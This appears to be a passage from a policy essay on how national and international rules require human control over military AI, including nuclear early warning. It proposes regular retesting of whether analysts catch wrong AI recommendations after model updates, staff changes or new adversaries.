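Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This standard is flexible, like the American one, because the involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set in advance. A 2024 defence ministry directive on dependable AI covers more than weapons and calls for teams to assess risks and test systems throughout their working lives. It could apply to software that helps assess whether another state is about to attack. Test designers decide whether to check if people catch the software's mistakes.

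A House of Lords committee concluded in December 2023 that the government had fallen short of its own aspirations for military AI, and asked for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticises secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. Overton works for Action on Armed Violence, which campaigns against the harm weapons do to civilians, but the complaint about secrecy is easy to accept because Britain does not publish its legal reviews of weapons.

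Allies with different standards may also have to act together, and a test passed under one country's rules may not satisfy another's. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, identifies three formulations of human control among Australia's coalition partners. It also describes targeting decisions in which officers have only seconds to authorise a strike.

### Nuclear promises

The promises about nuclear weapons bear most directly on resort to force. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning, where a false alarm would begin. The three governments did not define control or say how to test for it, so a president who had four minutes to act on a warning that nobody had checked would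 arguably satisfy the wording.

The American version is now less clear. A framework issued with a 2024 presidential memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove people from those actions. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the earlier one "and associated guidance". A classified annex may restore the rule, and the 2022 joint promise does not depend on that rule. The Senate bill would also have barred the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but AI could still have supplied all the evidence for a human decision.

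### The United Nations, and the United States and China

The 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Reuters reported that about 100 states wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Every party must consent, so any one can block or weaken the text.

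The conference president, Julien Thoni, expects the process to settle which weapons to forbid and which to regulate. The process could eventually require tests of human control, but it is about weapons, so it probably won't cover advice to a leader about starting a war.

The understanding between Trump and Xi might cover such advice. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported, and launching a major operation can be a resort to force. But a human who signs whatever the software proposes is still involved. Bessent also did not say what counts as major, so an automatic cyber response or a clash between drones might not qualify, even if it led to a war.

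Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account used a stronger phrase, that AI should be "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Without an agreed text, neither government can show that the other has broken the promise.

| Text | What it asks of people | Must anyone test for that? | Does it cover advice on starting a war? |
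|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Nothing explicit | No, only a legal review of the weapon | Probably not |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate human judgment | Partly, by testing weapons in realistic conditions | No |
| NSPM-11 | Ability to monitor and correct | Not explicitly | Yes, if a national security agency uses the system |
| British policy | Context-appropriate involvement | Partly, through general testing of AI | Possibly |
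| Nuclear promise of 2022 | Control and involvement, undefined | No | Yes, for nuclear weapons |
| UN instrument | Not yet written | Not yet written | Probably not |
| US-China understanding, as Bessent describes it | Presence | No | Yes, for major operations |

None of these texts explicitly requires anyone to measure how often people catch a wrong recommendation about going to war. A government could require such a test without waiting for a treaty, most simply by making approval of any system used in these decisions depend on an exercise like Arden's.

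### When to test again

A pass applies only to the software, people and conditions in the test. For weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an approved system if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Tests of human control should be repeated after the same kinds of changes, which include a model update or a new adversary, and also after changes in staff or tempo.

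A model update is a reason to retest, because analysts learn where a system tends to fail and a new version may fail elsewhere. This is true even if the new version is more accurate, because people check accurate systems less. A full exercise with 52 analysts takes 52 working days, so repeating it for six updates a year would take 312. Arden could instead replay several hundred old cases after each update, and run the full exercise only if the answers change by more than a limit it set beforehand. To do this, it has to know about each update. NSPM-11 helps American agencies by requiring them to ensure that no supplier can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

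New staff are a reason to retest. Suppose the analysts who took the test catch 90% of errors, newcomers catch 60%, and the pass mark is 80%. The team falls below the mark once newcomers make up more than a third of it. If newcomers take a quarter of the original analysts' posts each year, that happens after about 16 months. A new leader is also a reason to retest, at least to check whether doubts still reach the leader.

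**A new adversary** may move its forces differently or try to deceive the software. Arden should rewrite the scenarios rather than rerun the old ones with another country's name. Analysts who know Boral's exercises well may not know what another state's exercises look like.

**A faster tempo** should trigger a test when reports arrive faster, or deadlines are shorter, than in any earlier exercise. In a sudden crisis there will be no time to test, so Arden needs a rule for untested conditions, such as withholding the software's recommendation until two analysts have checked the evidence without it.

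A near miss should also trigger a test. Even without one, tests should take place regularly, because people's vigilance can fade while everything else stays the same, and once a year would be a reasonable start. If a government waives a test because of an emergency, the waiver should expire within days unless someone senior renews it in writing, since an untested system can do the most harm in an emergency.
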